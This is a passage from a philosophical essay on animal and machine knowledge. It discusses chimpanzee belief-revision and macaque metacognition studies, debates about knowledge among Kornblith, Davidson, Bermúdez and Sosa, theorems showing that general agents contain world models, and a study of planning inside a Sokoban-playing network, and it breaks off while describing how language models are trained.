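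According to *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, the 15 chimpanzees tested changed their choice significantly more often when the weaker clue came first (p < 0.001 in both experiments). A chimpanzee that always followed the latest clue would have switched equally often in either order. One that simply liked rattles would have done the opposite in the first experiment, leaving a box where it had seen food for one that rattled.

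A chimpanzee with a fixed ranking, trusting sight over sound and sound over traces, would still pass both tests without thinking about evidence. Engelmann seems to accept something like this, since he told Krywko (2025), in *The evolution of rationality*, that many other animals would probably pass.

In the third experiment, the chimpanzees heard a rattle from one box, saw food in another, and got no clue about a third. When the experimenter took away the box with the visible food, the chimpanzees mostly chose the one that had rattled. They must therefore have remembered the weaker clue even though they also had a stronger one. But an animal that ranked clues in a fixed order and had a good memory would make the same choice.

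The fourth experiment compared repeated evidence with new evidence. Shaking a box that has already rattled adds nothing, because whatever rattled before will rattle again. For the new evidence, according to ScienceAlert, the chimpanzee heard a second piece of food drop into the box. The chimpanzees were more likely to change their choice after the new clue than after the repeated one. A good reasoner would do the same, but the chimpanzees might instead have grown bored with the repeated sound, or wanted the box that seemed to hold more food.

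### A stone in the box

The fifth experiment is the most important. In the version Krywko describes, a chimpanzee heard a rattle from one box and saw a trail of peanuts leading to another. It chose the box that had rattled. The experimenter then took a stone out of that box. The stone could have caused the rattle, so the rattle was no longer a good reason to expect food there. On other trials the experimenter took out a leaf, which could not have rattled.

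The researchers also ran a visual version, in which the chimpanzees first saw what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a fully transparent screen. Across both versions, 22 chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often when the new information undermined the original clue (p < 0.001), with no sign that the effect differed between sight and sound. In 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*, Engelmann says no one had really believed the chimpanzees would succeed. Krywko reports that across all five experiments the chimpanzees followed the evidence in about 80% of cases, and that about 18 of 20 individuals showed the expected pattern.

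Some made-up numbers show why switching makes sense. Suppose a box is five times as likely to rattle if it holds the food as if the other box does, and a peanut trail is twice as likely to lead to the box with the food as to the other one. Each clue then multiplies the odds that the food is in the box it points to, by five for the rattle and by two for the trail.

| What the chimpanzee has observed | Odds that the food is in the first box | Better choice |
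|---|---|---|
| A rattle from the first box | 5 to 1 | First |
| The rattle, and a peanut trail to the second box | 5 to 2 | First |
| Both clues, then a leaf from the first box | 5 to 2 | First |
| Both clues, then a stone from the first box | 1 to 2 | Second |

In the last row, the box would have rattled with or without food in it, so the peanuts are the only evidence left.

Epistemologists call information like this an undermining defeater. It removes the support for a belief without supporting the opposite belief. An overriding defeater is direct evidence that the belief is false. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, give the example of a gazelle that sees no predators at a waterhole and takes it to be safe, but runs when it hears a rustle in the bushes. The gazelle only has to respond to the rustle, and doesn't have to judge how good its earlier evidence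 was. Melis and Monsó argue that to respond to some undermining defeaters, an animal has to identify something as evidence and judge it to be misleading. They call this reflective responsiveness to reasons, and consider it the strictest standard of rationality that philosophers have used to separate people from other animals.

Whether the chimpanzees met this standard depends on how they understood the stone. Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, object in a footnote that the study gave the animals overriding rather than undermining evidence. If the chimpanzees assumed that a box holds either a stone or food, never both, the stone showed that the food was somewhere else. They could then have switched boxes as unreflectively as the gazelle ran.

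This objection seems right that the experiment leaves the question open, but a further experiment could settle it. Suppose there were no peanut trail, and after removing the stone the experimenter offered a smaller but certain reward. A chimpanzee that thought only that the rattle was no longer evidence of food would have no reason to prefer either box, so the certain reward should tempt it. One that took the stone as proof that the food was elsewhere should confidently choose the second box. The experimenter could also remove a stone from a box in which the chimpanzee had seen food. If the chimpanzee left that box too, it would probably be avoiding stones rather than judging what the stone implied about a noise.

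Niederl and Virányi worry more generally that the results of earlier studies can be explained in more than one way. In one study, dogs stopped following a person's pointing after that person had repeatedly pointed to an empty container, but they followed a new person's pointing. The dogs might have judged the first person unreliable, or they might just have stopped associating that person's gestures with food. In another study, chimpanzees learned that a magnifying lens made a small grape look big, and began choosing the grape that looked smaller. They could have understood the illusion or learned a rule about which grape to avoid. Melis and Monsó think it's unlikely that they learned a rule, because chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn to choose the smaller of two things.

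Animals in such studies learn that a source is misleading through repeated disappointment, which changes behaviour even if the animal does not reason about the source. Niederl and Virányi suggest teaching an animal separately that a tunnel leads to food, that the tunnel is opaque, and that a competitor wants the food. If the animal then chose the opaque tunnel the first time a competitor was watching, past rewards could not have taught it to combine those facts.

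Other species have done less well on a related task. *Nonverbal Rationality?* reports that two-year-old children, dogs and pigs all responded to unreliability unselectively, though to different degrees. The children's result is a reason not to set the standard for knowledge too high, since few people would say a two-year-old knows nothing.

### Monkeys that decline a memory test

An animal can also assess its own state rather than an outside clue. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton tested whether rhesus macaques can tell when they have forgotten something. A monkey saw a picture on a screen and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others to earn a favourite food. On some trials, before the test pictures appeared, it could choose to decline the test and receive a less attractive food.

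*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a later study of an Arctic fox, summarises the results. The macaques became less accurate as the delay grew, and they declined tests after long delays. But when they could decline, they stayed accurate even after long delays.

The last result is the most important. Suppose that after a long delay a monkey remembers the picture half the time, and otherwise guesses among four. If it has to take every test, it will be right 62.5% of the time. If it declines half the tests at random, or because it has noticed that it does badly after long delays, it will still be right on 62.5% of the rest. But if it declines exactly when it has forgotten, it will be right on every test it takes. So if the monkey scores better on tests it chooses than on compulsory ones after the same delay, its choice must depend on something related to its memory. It can't have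 been reacting to how hard the test pictures looked, because it hadn't seen them yet.

The monkey might still have been reacting to something other than its memory. If it was looking away when the first picture appeared, it could have learned to decline the test after looking away. Later experiments make this explanation less likely. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed macaques five pictures in a row and then asked which of two had come first. The monkeys made more mistakes about pictures that had appeared close together, and were more likely to avoid those tests. A lapse of attention doesn't easily explain why they avoided these pairs. But they could see both pictures while deciding whether to take the test, so they might have declined just because they hesitated between the two.

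In another study described in the fox paper, macaques placed a bet after answering. They chose the high-confidence symbol, which offered a larger reward but risked leaving them with nothing, more often when they had answered correctly. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that macaques also tend to decline a memory test when the experimenter has shown them no picture to remember. Each study has a possible simpler explanation, but no single explanation fits all the studies equally well.

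The best remaining alternative is that a weak memory makes a monkey hesitate, and the hesitation makes the safe option attractive. The monkey would be responding to the strength of its memory without thinking of it as a memory. Even so, it would have some information about how good its memory is and would use that information to decide when to rely on the memory, which a thermostat with a drifting sensor cannot do.

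### Plovers that pretend to be injured

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues that knowledge doesn't require reflection. His argument begins with the claim, in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), that epistemologists should study knowledge itself rather than people's concept of it, just as chemists study acids rather than what people think about them. *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* (2007), a handout from a Harvard philosophy seminar, compares his approach to collecting rocks. A collector starts with stones that look alike and investigates whether they share an underlying structure. If they do, that structure defines the kind, and the collector may find that some of the original stones don't belong to it.

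Kornblith thinks knowledge is a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature regardless of how people classify things. He takes a natural kind to be a cluster of properties that support one another and stay together as conditions change. He thinks cognitive ethology, the study of animals' mental abilities and behaviour, has found the cluster that makes up knowledge.

One of his examples is Carolyn Ristau's research on piping plovers, small shorebirds that nest on open ground. When a predator approaches the nest, a plover may move away dragging a wing as if it were broken, and the predator follows because the bird looks easy to catch. Ristau investigated whether the plover wants to lead the intruder away or is only acting by reflex. In other experiments, she found that plovers can learn to distinguish threatening human intruders from safe ones.

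Kornblith thinks that explaining how a bird responds to an intruder near its nest requires talk of beliefs and desires. The bird's movements differ each time, depending on where the nest and the intruder are, but each time it wants the intruder to leave and has a belief about where the intruder is. A description of muscles and nerves would leave out this common pattern.

So far the explanation needs only a belief, true or false, since a plover that mistook a harmless animal for a fox would put on the same display. But Kornblith also wants to explain why plovers can form such beliefs. The ability must have helped their ancestors save their eggs, and a display based on a false belief about where the fox is may not save them. A few lucky guesses wouldn't help enough either, since natural selection works over many generations. Kornblith concludes that the species' success depends on true beliefs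 from a reliable process. He says this is what ethologists mean by knowledge, and it is also how reliabilists define it.

The seminar handout identifies a tension in the argument: if reliable true beliefs explain everything that needs explaining, it isn't clear that calling them knowledge adds anything. Kornblith could reply that calling water H₂O doesn't add a second substance either, and that ethologists have discovered what knowledge is just as chemists discovered what water is. But this reply works only if ethologists and philosophers are talking about the same thing, which the critics doubt.

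Roth makes a harsher objection in a review that shares the title of Kornblith's book, *Knowledge and its Place in Nature*. Kornblith describes ravens that distract a hawk and steal its egg. Roth says that adding "the ravens know something" doesn't help anyone predict this any better than the observation that ravens do such things. He thinks Kornblith brings truth into the explanation by building it into his definition of knowledge.

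Roth's objection holds for familiar behaviour but is weaker when an animal faces something new. If a plover has learned that a particular person is dangerous, an observer can use that to predict how the bird will react to the person in a place where the two have never met. This doesn't fully answer Roth, because the observer need only assume that the bird has a belief, not that it has knowledge.

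A more serious problem is that natural selection doesn't always favour reliable beliefs. The handout mentions this doubt, and the jumpy mouse that ran from 300 harmless rustles illustrates it. Selection could preserve a similar alarm in plovers, since a bird that ignores one fox may lose all its eggs. The plover needs much better information about where the intruder is, because otherwise it may lead the fox toward the nest. So Kornblith's explanation probably works for the plover's beliefs about location but may fail for its beliefs about danger.

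### Whether belief needs language

Donald Davidson would have objected to an earlier step in the argument, because he denied that plovers have beliefs. One of his reasons was that beliefs depend on other beliefs. In "Rational Animals" (1982) he discusses a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak tree. People would say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, it is hard to say whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. Davidson thought the dog could not believe anything about a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water.

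Davidson's other reason concerned error. Suppose a man believes he has a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. He is surprised because he realises his belief was false. Davidson held that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of a belief, including the idea that a belief may be true or false whatever the believer thinks. He argued that a creature can get this idea only by communicating in language about a world it shares with others.

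The argument about the dog shows that English words may describe its beliefs badly, not that it has none. An experimenter can find out which features of the tree matter to the dog, for instance by testing whether it would bark up a pole that the cat had climbed. Melis and Monsó similarly say that animals' concepts may not match the words people use for them, but that careful experiments can reduce the mismatch.

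The argument about error combines two claims that are both open to doubt. One is that a believer must understand that beliefs can be false. But it seems possible to have a false belief without understanding this. A two-year-old who looks for her shoes in the wrong cupboard seems to have one, although children usually can't explain false beliefs until they are about four.

The other claim is that this idea requires language. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024), chimpanzees chose one of two cups and could then exchange their choice for a smaller but certain reward. They exchanged it more often if they hadn't been able to see which cup the food went into. The researchers found the same effect when they instead varied the number of possible hiding places. The chimpanzees behaved like people who realise they may have guessed wrong.

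Davidson could reply that the chimpanzees were responding only to a low chance of food, and were not thinking about whether a belief was false. No result of this kind would refute him, since he could say the same about any animal that can't talk. But his position becomes less attractive as more of an animal's behaviour depends on how likely the animal is to be wrong. He would have to say that chimpanzees have no beliefs, even though they hedge, remember weaker evidence and abandon bad clues.

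### One kind of knowledge or several

José Luis Bermúdez grants animals more than Davidson does, but he also thinks Kornblith is wrong. In *Knowledge, Naturalism, and Cognitive Ethology* (2006), he argues that even people's unreflective knowledge involves forms of logical reasoning that animals without language can't carry out. If a woman knows that her umbrella is either at home or at work, and doesn't find it at home, she knows at once that it is at work. She has used logic without needing to reflect on her reasons. If Bermúdez is right, the knowledge that ethologists study in animals differs from people's ordinary knowledge.

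More generally, he thinks that logic requires thinking about how one thought relates to another, and that this is possible only when the thoughts are in words. He accepts that animals can do something simpler, such as treating the presence and absence of a predator as contraries.

The umbrella inference is called a disjunctive syllogism: A or B, not A, therefore B. Jones and Call tested a version of it by letting chimpanzees choose a cup and then giving them information about the other cup. The chimpanzees adjusted their behaviour, and Jones and Call conclude that this inference doesn't require language. If a chimpanzee is more willing to refuse a certain reward in favour of the cup it chose after learning that the other cup is empty, it has probably connected the two cups. The simplest alternative is that it avoids an empty cup and takes whatever is left, but that shouldn't make it more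 confident about the cup it chose.

Bermúdez could still say that the chimpanzee has only learned that food is in one place when it is missing from the other. The evidence for his general claim is mixed. Melis and Monsó mention studies in which children under three and many animals struggled with this kind of inference. If young children can't make it, his argument may also separate their knowledge from that of adults.

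Even if Bermúdez is right about logic, a reliable process that uses logic is still a reliable process, so Kornblith can accept that people have more ways of reaching the truth than plovers do and still hold that both have the same kind of knowledge. He also says that the success of ethology should decide the matter, and accepts that neuroscience could in principle overturn ethologists' explanations.

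In *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind*, Andreas Stephens (2016) agrees with Kornblith that knowledge is a natural phenomenon that science can investigate, but he finds a different problem in neuroscience. Kornblith trusts cognitive ethology because knowledge plays an explanatory role there. Stephens points out that it also plays one in other successful sciences, and that not all of them use the reliabilist definition. He therefore thinks Kornblith should accept more than one kind of knowledge.

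*Three levels of naturalistic knowledge* describes a proposal by Stephens and Peter Gärdenfors that knowledge has three levels. Knowledge-how depends on procedural memory, which stores skills. Knowledge-what depends on semantic memory and covers concepts and what things are like. Knowledge-that depends on episodic memory, which stores particular events. A plover might know how to drag its wing and what a fox is, and perhaps that this fox came by yesterday.

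There is good evidence that skills are a separate kind of knowledge, because people with severe amnesia can learn a new skill without remembering that they practised it. The third category is less convincing. Most people know that Paris is in France without remembering when they learned it, so knowing that something is true doesn't seem to depend on episodic memory as the proposal suggests. Still, Stephens's main argument doesn't rely on this list, because once explanatory success is the test, ethologists have no special right to decide what knowledge is.

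### Animal knowledge and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa also recognises more than one kind of knowledge, but he divides them by how the knower relates to her own belief. He often compares a belief to an archer's shot. If one gust blows a good archer's arrow off course and another blows it back, the shot is skilful and hits the target, but it doesn't hit because of the skill. Animal knowledge, for Sosa, is belief that is true because of the believer's ability. Reflective knowledge also requires the believer to have a view of why the belief is trustworthy.

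On this account, if ants have beliefs at all, a desert ant that has tracked its path properly has animal knowledge of where its nest is. If someone carried the ant away and someone else happened to put it back in the same spot, its home vector would be right again, but only by luck.

The macaques that declined memory tests don't fit neatly on either side of the boundary. In his later work, Sosa considers a hunter who must decide which shots to take as well as how to shoot. A good hunter lets a distant target go if she is likely to miss. The macaques seem to make a similar choice, answering when they are likely to be right and declining when they are not. This takes more than a reliable memory, but it doesn't require a view of why the memory is reliable.

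The chimpanzees may be slightly further along. If seeing the stone really made them discount the rattle as evidence of food, they kept track of which clue supported their choice and gave up the choice when that clue failed. Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that such behaviour shows an awareness of why one holds a belief. That may be too strong, because an animal could recalculate where the food is from everything it has seen and heard without thinking about its own beliefs. To show that a chimpanzee has a view about how reliable a source is, an experimenter would have to show that, after one box's rattle has misled it, the chimpanzee distrusts that box the first time it hears the rattle in a new setting, but still trusts other boxes.

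People also ask one another for reasons, which Robert Brandom regards as essential to knowledge. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Schleihauf agrees that giving and asking for reasons is what makes human beings special. Chimpanzees seem to take some account of others' evidence. In an experiment described in the conference abstract, 22 chimpanzees saw a competitor choose the opposite box from theirs. They changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they themselves did. This result is less secure than the others (p = 0.043), and the experiment didn't involve anyone explaining a choice. Kornblith replies to Brandom, in a passage that Roth quotes, that reliability is the standard for judging a community's practices, and a group could exchange reasons and still be wrong about everything.

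Kornblith also doubts that reflection deserves a category of its own. According to Stephens, he argues that introspection is often unreliable and that people rely largely on processes they can't observe in themselves. Reflecting on a belief improves it only if the reflection is reliable too. Sosa need not disagree, since on his account reflective knowledge includes animal knowledge and adds to it.

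A chimpanzee that can discount a misleading rattle will find food more often than one that trusts every rattle, even if neither can say why. Sensitivity to reasons makes the first chimpanzee more reliable, which is a benefit by Kornblith's own standard. But the second may still know where the food is on the many occasions when the rattle does come from food.

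## Artificial agents with many goals, and the proof that they contain a model

Engineers can give an artificial agent any goal they can write down, so they can test it on thousands of different goals, which nobody can do with a chimpanzee. If the agent succeeds at nearly all of them, it must have learned something about its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, even if nobody built one into it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that an agent doesn't need such a model, because the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour can come from a loop of sensing and acting.

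### Goals, depth and regret

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability Pₛₛ′(a), called a transition probability. These probabilities never change. The agent always observes which state it is in, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities, because the estimates can be used to simulate the results of any course of action.

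Suppose that when a robot in the hall pushes the sticky garden door, it gets into the garden 30% of the time. Here s is the hall, a is the push, s′ is the garden, and Pₛₛ′(a) is 0.3.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal puts several of these simple goals in order, and the number of them is its depth. "Fetch the key, then open the shed, then return to the charger" has a depth of three. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a broken machine or finding an engineer, and a good agent attempts whichever is more likely to work.

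The agent need not be perfect. Its regret is the gap between the best possible chance of success and its own, divided by the best possible chance. If the best strategy would achieve a goal 80% of the time and the agent achieves it 60% of the time, its regret is 0.25.

Now take an agent whose regret is at most δ on every goal of depth n or less, where n is greater than 1. According to the theorem, its choices alone determine an estimate P̂ₛₛ′(a) of every transition probability, with an error of at most

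|P̂ₛₛ′(a) − Pₛₛ′(a)| ≤ √( 2Pₛₛ′(a)(1 − Pₛₛ′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error limit falls as the agent performs better and as it handles deeper goals, and depth can make up for poor performance. Even if the robot succeeded only a tenth as often as it could, doing so on all goals up to a depth of about 1,700 would guarantee an estimate within 0.05 for the garden door. The theorem holds no matter how engineers built or trained the agent.

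### Reading a probability off a choice

The proof includes a procedure for extracting the estimates. An observer offers the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left and then get through the garden door at most k times in ten attempts, or turn right and then get through more than k times in ten. It returns to the hall after each attempt. The robot's first turn reveals its choice, so the observer doesn't have to watch the attempts. The observer then repeats the offer with a higher k.

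| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | More than k |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | More than k |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | More than k |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | At most k |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | At most k |

With ten attempts, a perfect robot switches at k = 3. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from the switch point and divide by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of 2.5/10, or 0.25. With 100 attempts, it would switch at k = 30 and the estimate would be 0.295. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, so a goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21 and a goal with 100 attempts has a depth of 201.

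A worse robot makes the switch point less certain. If its regret can be as high as 0.5, it may already choose "at most k" at k = 2, because that option's 38.3% chance is more than half of the other's 61.7%. It may also wait until k = 4, so the estimate could be 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35. Rare outcomes are the hardest to estimate. If the door opened only one time in a hundred, a perfect robot would bet on no successes in ten attempts, and the observer would conclude that the door never opens.

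Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount, and recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition, but the procedure still worked fairly well.

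However, these agents had explicit world models, which they had learned while wandering and used to choose their actions. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, but not that an agent trained without a model acquires one.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The error limit is useless for goals of depth one, either because short-sighted agents need no model or because the proof isn't strong enough to find it. A second theorem shows that the first explanation is right. Richens and colleagues proved that even when an agent performs perfectly on every goal that its next action can achieve, its choices put no limits on any transition probability.

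Such an agent only has to know which action is best. If the robot could also push the garden door with its shoulder, it would need to know whether that works better than pushing with its arm. It could choose correctly without knowing whether the two methods work 30% and 20% of the time or 90% and 80%. We might learn which method is better from its choice, but not how well either works.

The same is largely true of an agent with a single long-term goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an observer who knew nothing about an environment would learn from being told the best action in each state for collecting one kind of reward. The amount in bits is the number of states times log₂ of the number of actions. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ ways to assign an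 action to every state, and each is best in an equal share of the possible environments, so the observer would learn about 46 bits. Describing the environment completely would take 1,900 separate probabilities.

These results explain why simple devices can do well without a world model. A wall thermostat has one goal and two actions, and needs to know only which action suits the present temperature. *E. coli* fits the results less exactly, because its progress adds up over many runs and it can't observe its surroundings reliably. But it doesn't have to choose between long sequences of different goals, so the first theorem gives no reason to think it has a model of its surroundings.

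Neither theorem shows that simple systems lack models. A leaf needs an estimate of the time until dawn for the single task of rationing its starch, because it can't sense dawn in advance. The theorems concern what an agent must have if it has many goals, and an agent may have a model for some other reason.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and always observes its state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

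An agent that acts at random can hide some of its information. If it chose between the observer's two alternatives by tossing a coin, it would succeed half the time, so its regret would never exceed 0.5 and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires a regret below 0.5. The observer looks for the point where the agent becomes more likely to choose one alternative than the other. For the garden door, with 100 attempts and a regret of at most 0.2, the error limit rises from about 0.05 to about 0.08.

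The result for hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. For example, a blindfolded woman wandering around a house at random will eventually push the garden door from the hall ten times. Suppose she has to bet beforehand on whether it will open more than three of those times. If she bets well on this and similar questions, we can work out from her bets how often the door opens, even if she never finds out which door she has pushed.

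Cifuentes points out that the agent needs very little skill at navigating to pass this test. It has to choose the more likely alternative at the start, and can then move at random. It may also achieve its goal without knowing that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, the result would not hold, because an agent to which everything looked the same could perform perfectly without any information about the house.

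This suggests a criticism of the original theorem. Its test goals are almost questions about the probabilities, so it is not very surprising that a good agent's answers reveal them. Harwood and colleagues call this class of goals unnatural because they think succeeding at them amounts to modelling the individual transition probabilities.

Cifuentes partly answers this by showing that simpler goals are enough. The observer can offer the robot a choice between getting through the door several times in a row and failing several times in a row. Suppose the robot would rather try for two successes than ten failures, but would rather try for ten failures than three successes. If the robot is perfect, the door must open between about 24.5% and 30.2% of the time. Each of these goals has only two alternatives, whereas the original goals combine every possible order of successes and failures. So an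 agent can reveal a model even if it is much less general than the first theorem assumed. But it must still compare the chances of long runs of events, which few animals have any reason to do.

### Competence in some places and not others

Another criticism concerns the requirement that the agent do reasonably well on every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that an imperfect agent can't meet this requirement as goals get deeper, at least if it chooses its actions from its present state and goal alone. For any regret limit below 1, some sufficiently deep goal makes the agent exceed it, because small failures add up. For example, if a robot takes a route with a 99% chance of success when it could take one that always works, it will succeed 500 times in a row less than 1% of the time.

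An agent with a high failure rate at every depth, like the one that succeeds a tenth as often as it could, is therefore mostly a mathematical possibility. Lu and colleagues instead test each transition separately. If the agent does well on goals that depend on one transition, its choices give an accurate estimate of that transition's probability, even if it does badly on other goals.

They demonstrated this in a maze with 625 states. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they put these at transitions that had passed the test, but it often went round in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. Their test requires knowing the true probability, so it can be used to confirm that an agent is right about a place but not to find out what the place is like. They also showed why behaviour alone can mislead an observer. If an agent does badly, the observer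 can construct an imaginary environment in which its choices would have been good, and then wrongly credit the agent with an accurate model of the real environment.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead requires low regret only on average. The average error in the recovered probabilities is then small too. But one part of the limit on this error depends on the average regret and doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper, so the agent may remain wrong about some transitions. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between things that its goals never test. This fits the finding that the simulated frogs needed more accurate senses when they had more tasks.

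### Whether a recoverable model is a model in use

Richens and colleagues say that the agent's policy, meaning its choices for every goal and situation, encodes a world model. They don't claim that the agent uses the model, for example to plan, or that the theorem settles what the agent knows.

A robot following a lookup table could reveal the probabilities that govern its environment without ever predicting anything. The environment in the paper's experiment has 2,000 transition probabilities, which gives about 200,000 test goals with 100 attempts at each. An engineer who knew the probabilities could write down the right first move for every goal, along with directions for getting from any state to any other, in a table small enough to fit on a phone. A robot that followed the table would perform perfectly on those goals, and an observer could recover the probabilities from its choices.

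The table does seem to contain a model, because the entries for the garden door change at k = 30, which corresponds to the door's real behaviour. This is a better reason for attributing a model than an observer's ability to interpret a thermostat as having beliefs, because the recovered probabilities have to match the environment and the observer can't choose them freely. But the robot could use each entry for only one goal, so if someone gave it a goal that wasn't in the table, it couldn't use the garden door entries to work out what to do.

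The number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth, so an agent that can handle all of them couldn't realistically store a separate answer for each. It would need a compact way to produce the answers, and estimates of the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This is a strong practical argument, but it isn't part of what the theorem proves.

Another theorem, from *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), does establish something about the inside of an agent. It concerns an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. Suppose a robot might be in either of two buildings with identical lobbies. The left-hand stairs lead to the office in one building and the right-hand stairs in the other. If the robot does nearly as well as possible in both buildings, and has to pass through the lobby to do so, then its memory on reaching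 the lobby must usually differ between them, because it can't tell from its present view which way to go.

That memory corresponds to part of the world and guides what the robot does, so it is a model in the ordinary sense. It may be very small, since a single bit could distinguish the two buildings. Yamin and colleagues also prove that if the memory contains enough information to predict how well each action would serve a range of test goals, an observer could approximately decode the local transition probabilities from it.

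### Inside a network that plays Sokoban

Researchers can also look for a model inside an agent directly. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The network learned from rewards over 250 million moves. Engineers call such an agent model-free because it has no separate component for predicting the results of its actions.

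Bush and colleagues suspected that the network nevertheless represented two facts about each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which a box would next leave it. They trained simple classifiers to read these facts from the network's internal activity. These classifiers did far better than similar ones given only the puzzle, so the network itself seems to have computed much of the answer.

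The decoded facts, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at a time. In some puzzles it started with a short route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one over the first few steps. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate, which would be expected if the network was still computing them.

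These results could still be a by-product of whatever chose the moves, so the researchers changed the plans. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the long one as the way to go. In 200 puzzles about the player's route, changing the last of the network's three layers made it take the long way 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. In another 200 puzzles about a box's route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Changing the first layer had a weaker effect on boxes, at 56.2%, but this was still well above the 31.5% for random changes.

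Richens and colleagues warn that experiments like this can be circular. If researchers assume that an agent will act consistently with whatever they make it represent, they have already assumed much of what it means to have a causal model. But the Sokoban study tested for this consistency and could have failed to find it. If the plans had been a by-product, changing them would not have sent the player and the boxes along the chosen routes so often.

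The plan that the classifiers decoded is not quite a world model, because it covers what the player and boxes would do but not what would happen if they did something else. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that a similar Sokoban network has some of what is missing. The connections that extend a route encode how each move changes a position, so they contain part of a transition model. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route develop.

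The two studies are good evidence that a network can learn a partial world model that nobody built in, and use it to choose its actions. They don't show that every capable agent does so. These networks process the puzzle square by square, which suits Sokoban very well. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network, but they say it is still unclear whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

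### What this adds to Worley's argument

The revised version of Worley's third step is that an agent needs an accurate world model to steer successfully toward any goal. The thermostat shows that this is false for a single goal, but these theorems prove something close to it for an agent that is good at many goals, including ones that take several steps. Such an agent can't be badly wrong about what its actions will lead to, at least where that matters to its goals. The theorems are the best support for any part of Worley's argument, and because they are mathematical, they apply regardless of what the agent is made of.

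His fourth step, from a map to knowledge, is a separate claim, so the proof doesn't show that the agent knows anything. Accounts of knowledge differ in how much they require beyond a map. On Stalnaker's account, there is a good case that the Sokoban network has knowledge, since it has information about where boxes can go and uses it to guide many different moves. Luck is also unlikely to explain an agent's success on thousands of goals, whereas it could explain why the heating timer was right when its owner had guessed the time. Davidson and Brandom would still object that neither the robot nor the network can say what it believes or why.

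The theorems also assume that the transition probabilities stay the same, so they don't show whether the agent could correct itself if those probabilities changed. Suppose someone oils the garden door, and it now opens 90% of the time. A robot that had performed perfectly could keep making the same choices, and an observer would still infer from them that the door opens about 30% of the time.

Adapting to changes of this kind may take knowledge that an agent didn't need for its original goals. Richens and colleagues describe a case where two features of the environment are always linked and one causes the other. If two lamps always light up together because the first switches on the second, a robot can achieve every goal involving the lamps without knowing which one controls the other, but it would need to know this to predict what will happen when someone removes the first lamp.

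## What a language model knows

A language model learns first from text, unlike the networks that play Sokoban, which learned by pushing boxes. It is a large neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token, a word or part of a word, that might come next. During training, a program adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually followed. The usual measure of error is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right token, so a probability of 0.25 gives an error of 2 bits and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.15 bits. After the network has gone through trillions of tokens, its developers train it further by reward. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes the standard method. The network first imitates examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of its answers, a second network learns to predict which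 answers they prefer, and the developers adjust the language model to score well with that second network. In mathematics and programming, they also reward answers that pass a program's check.

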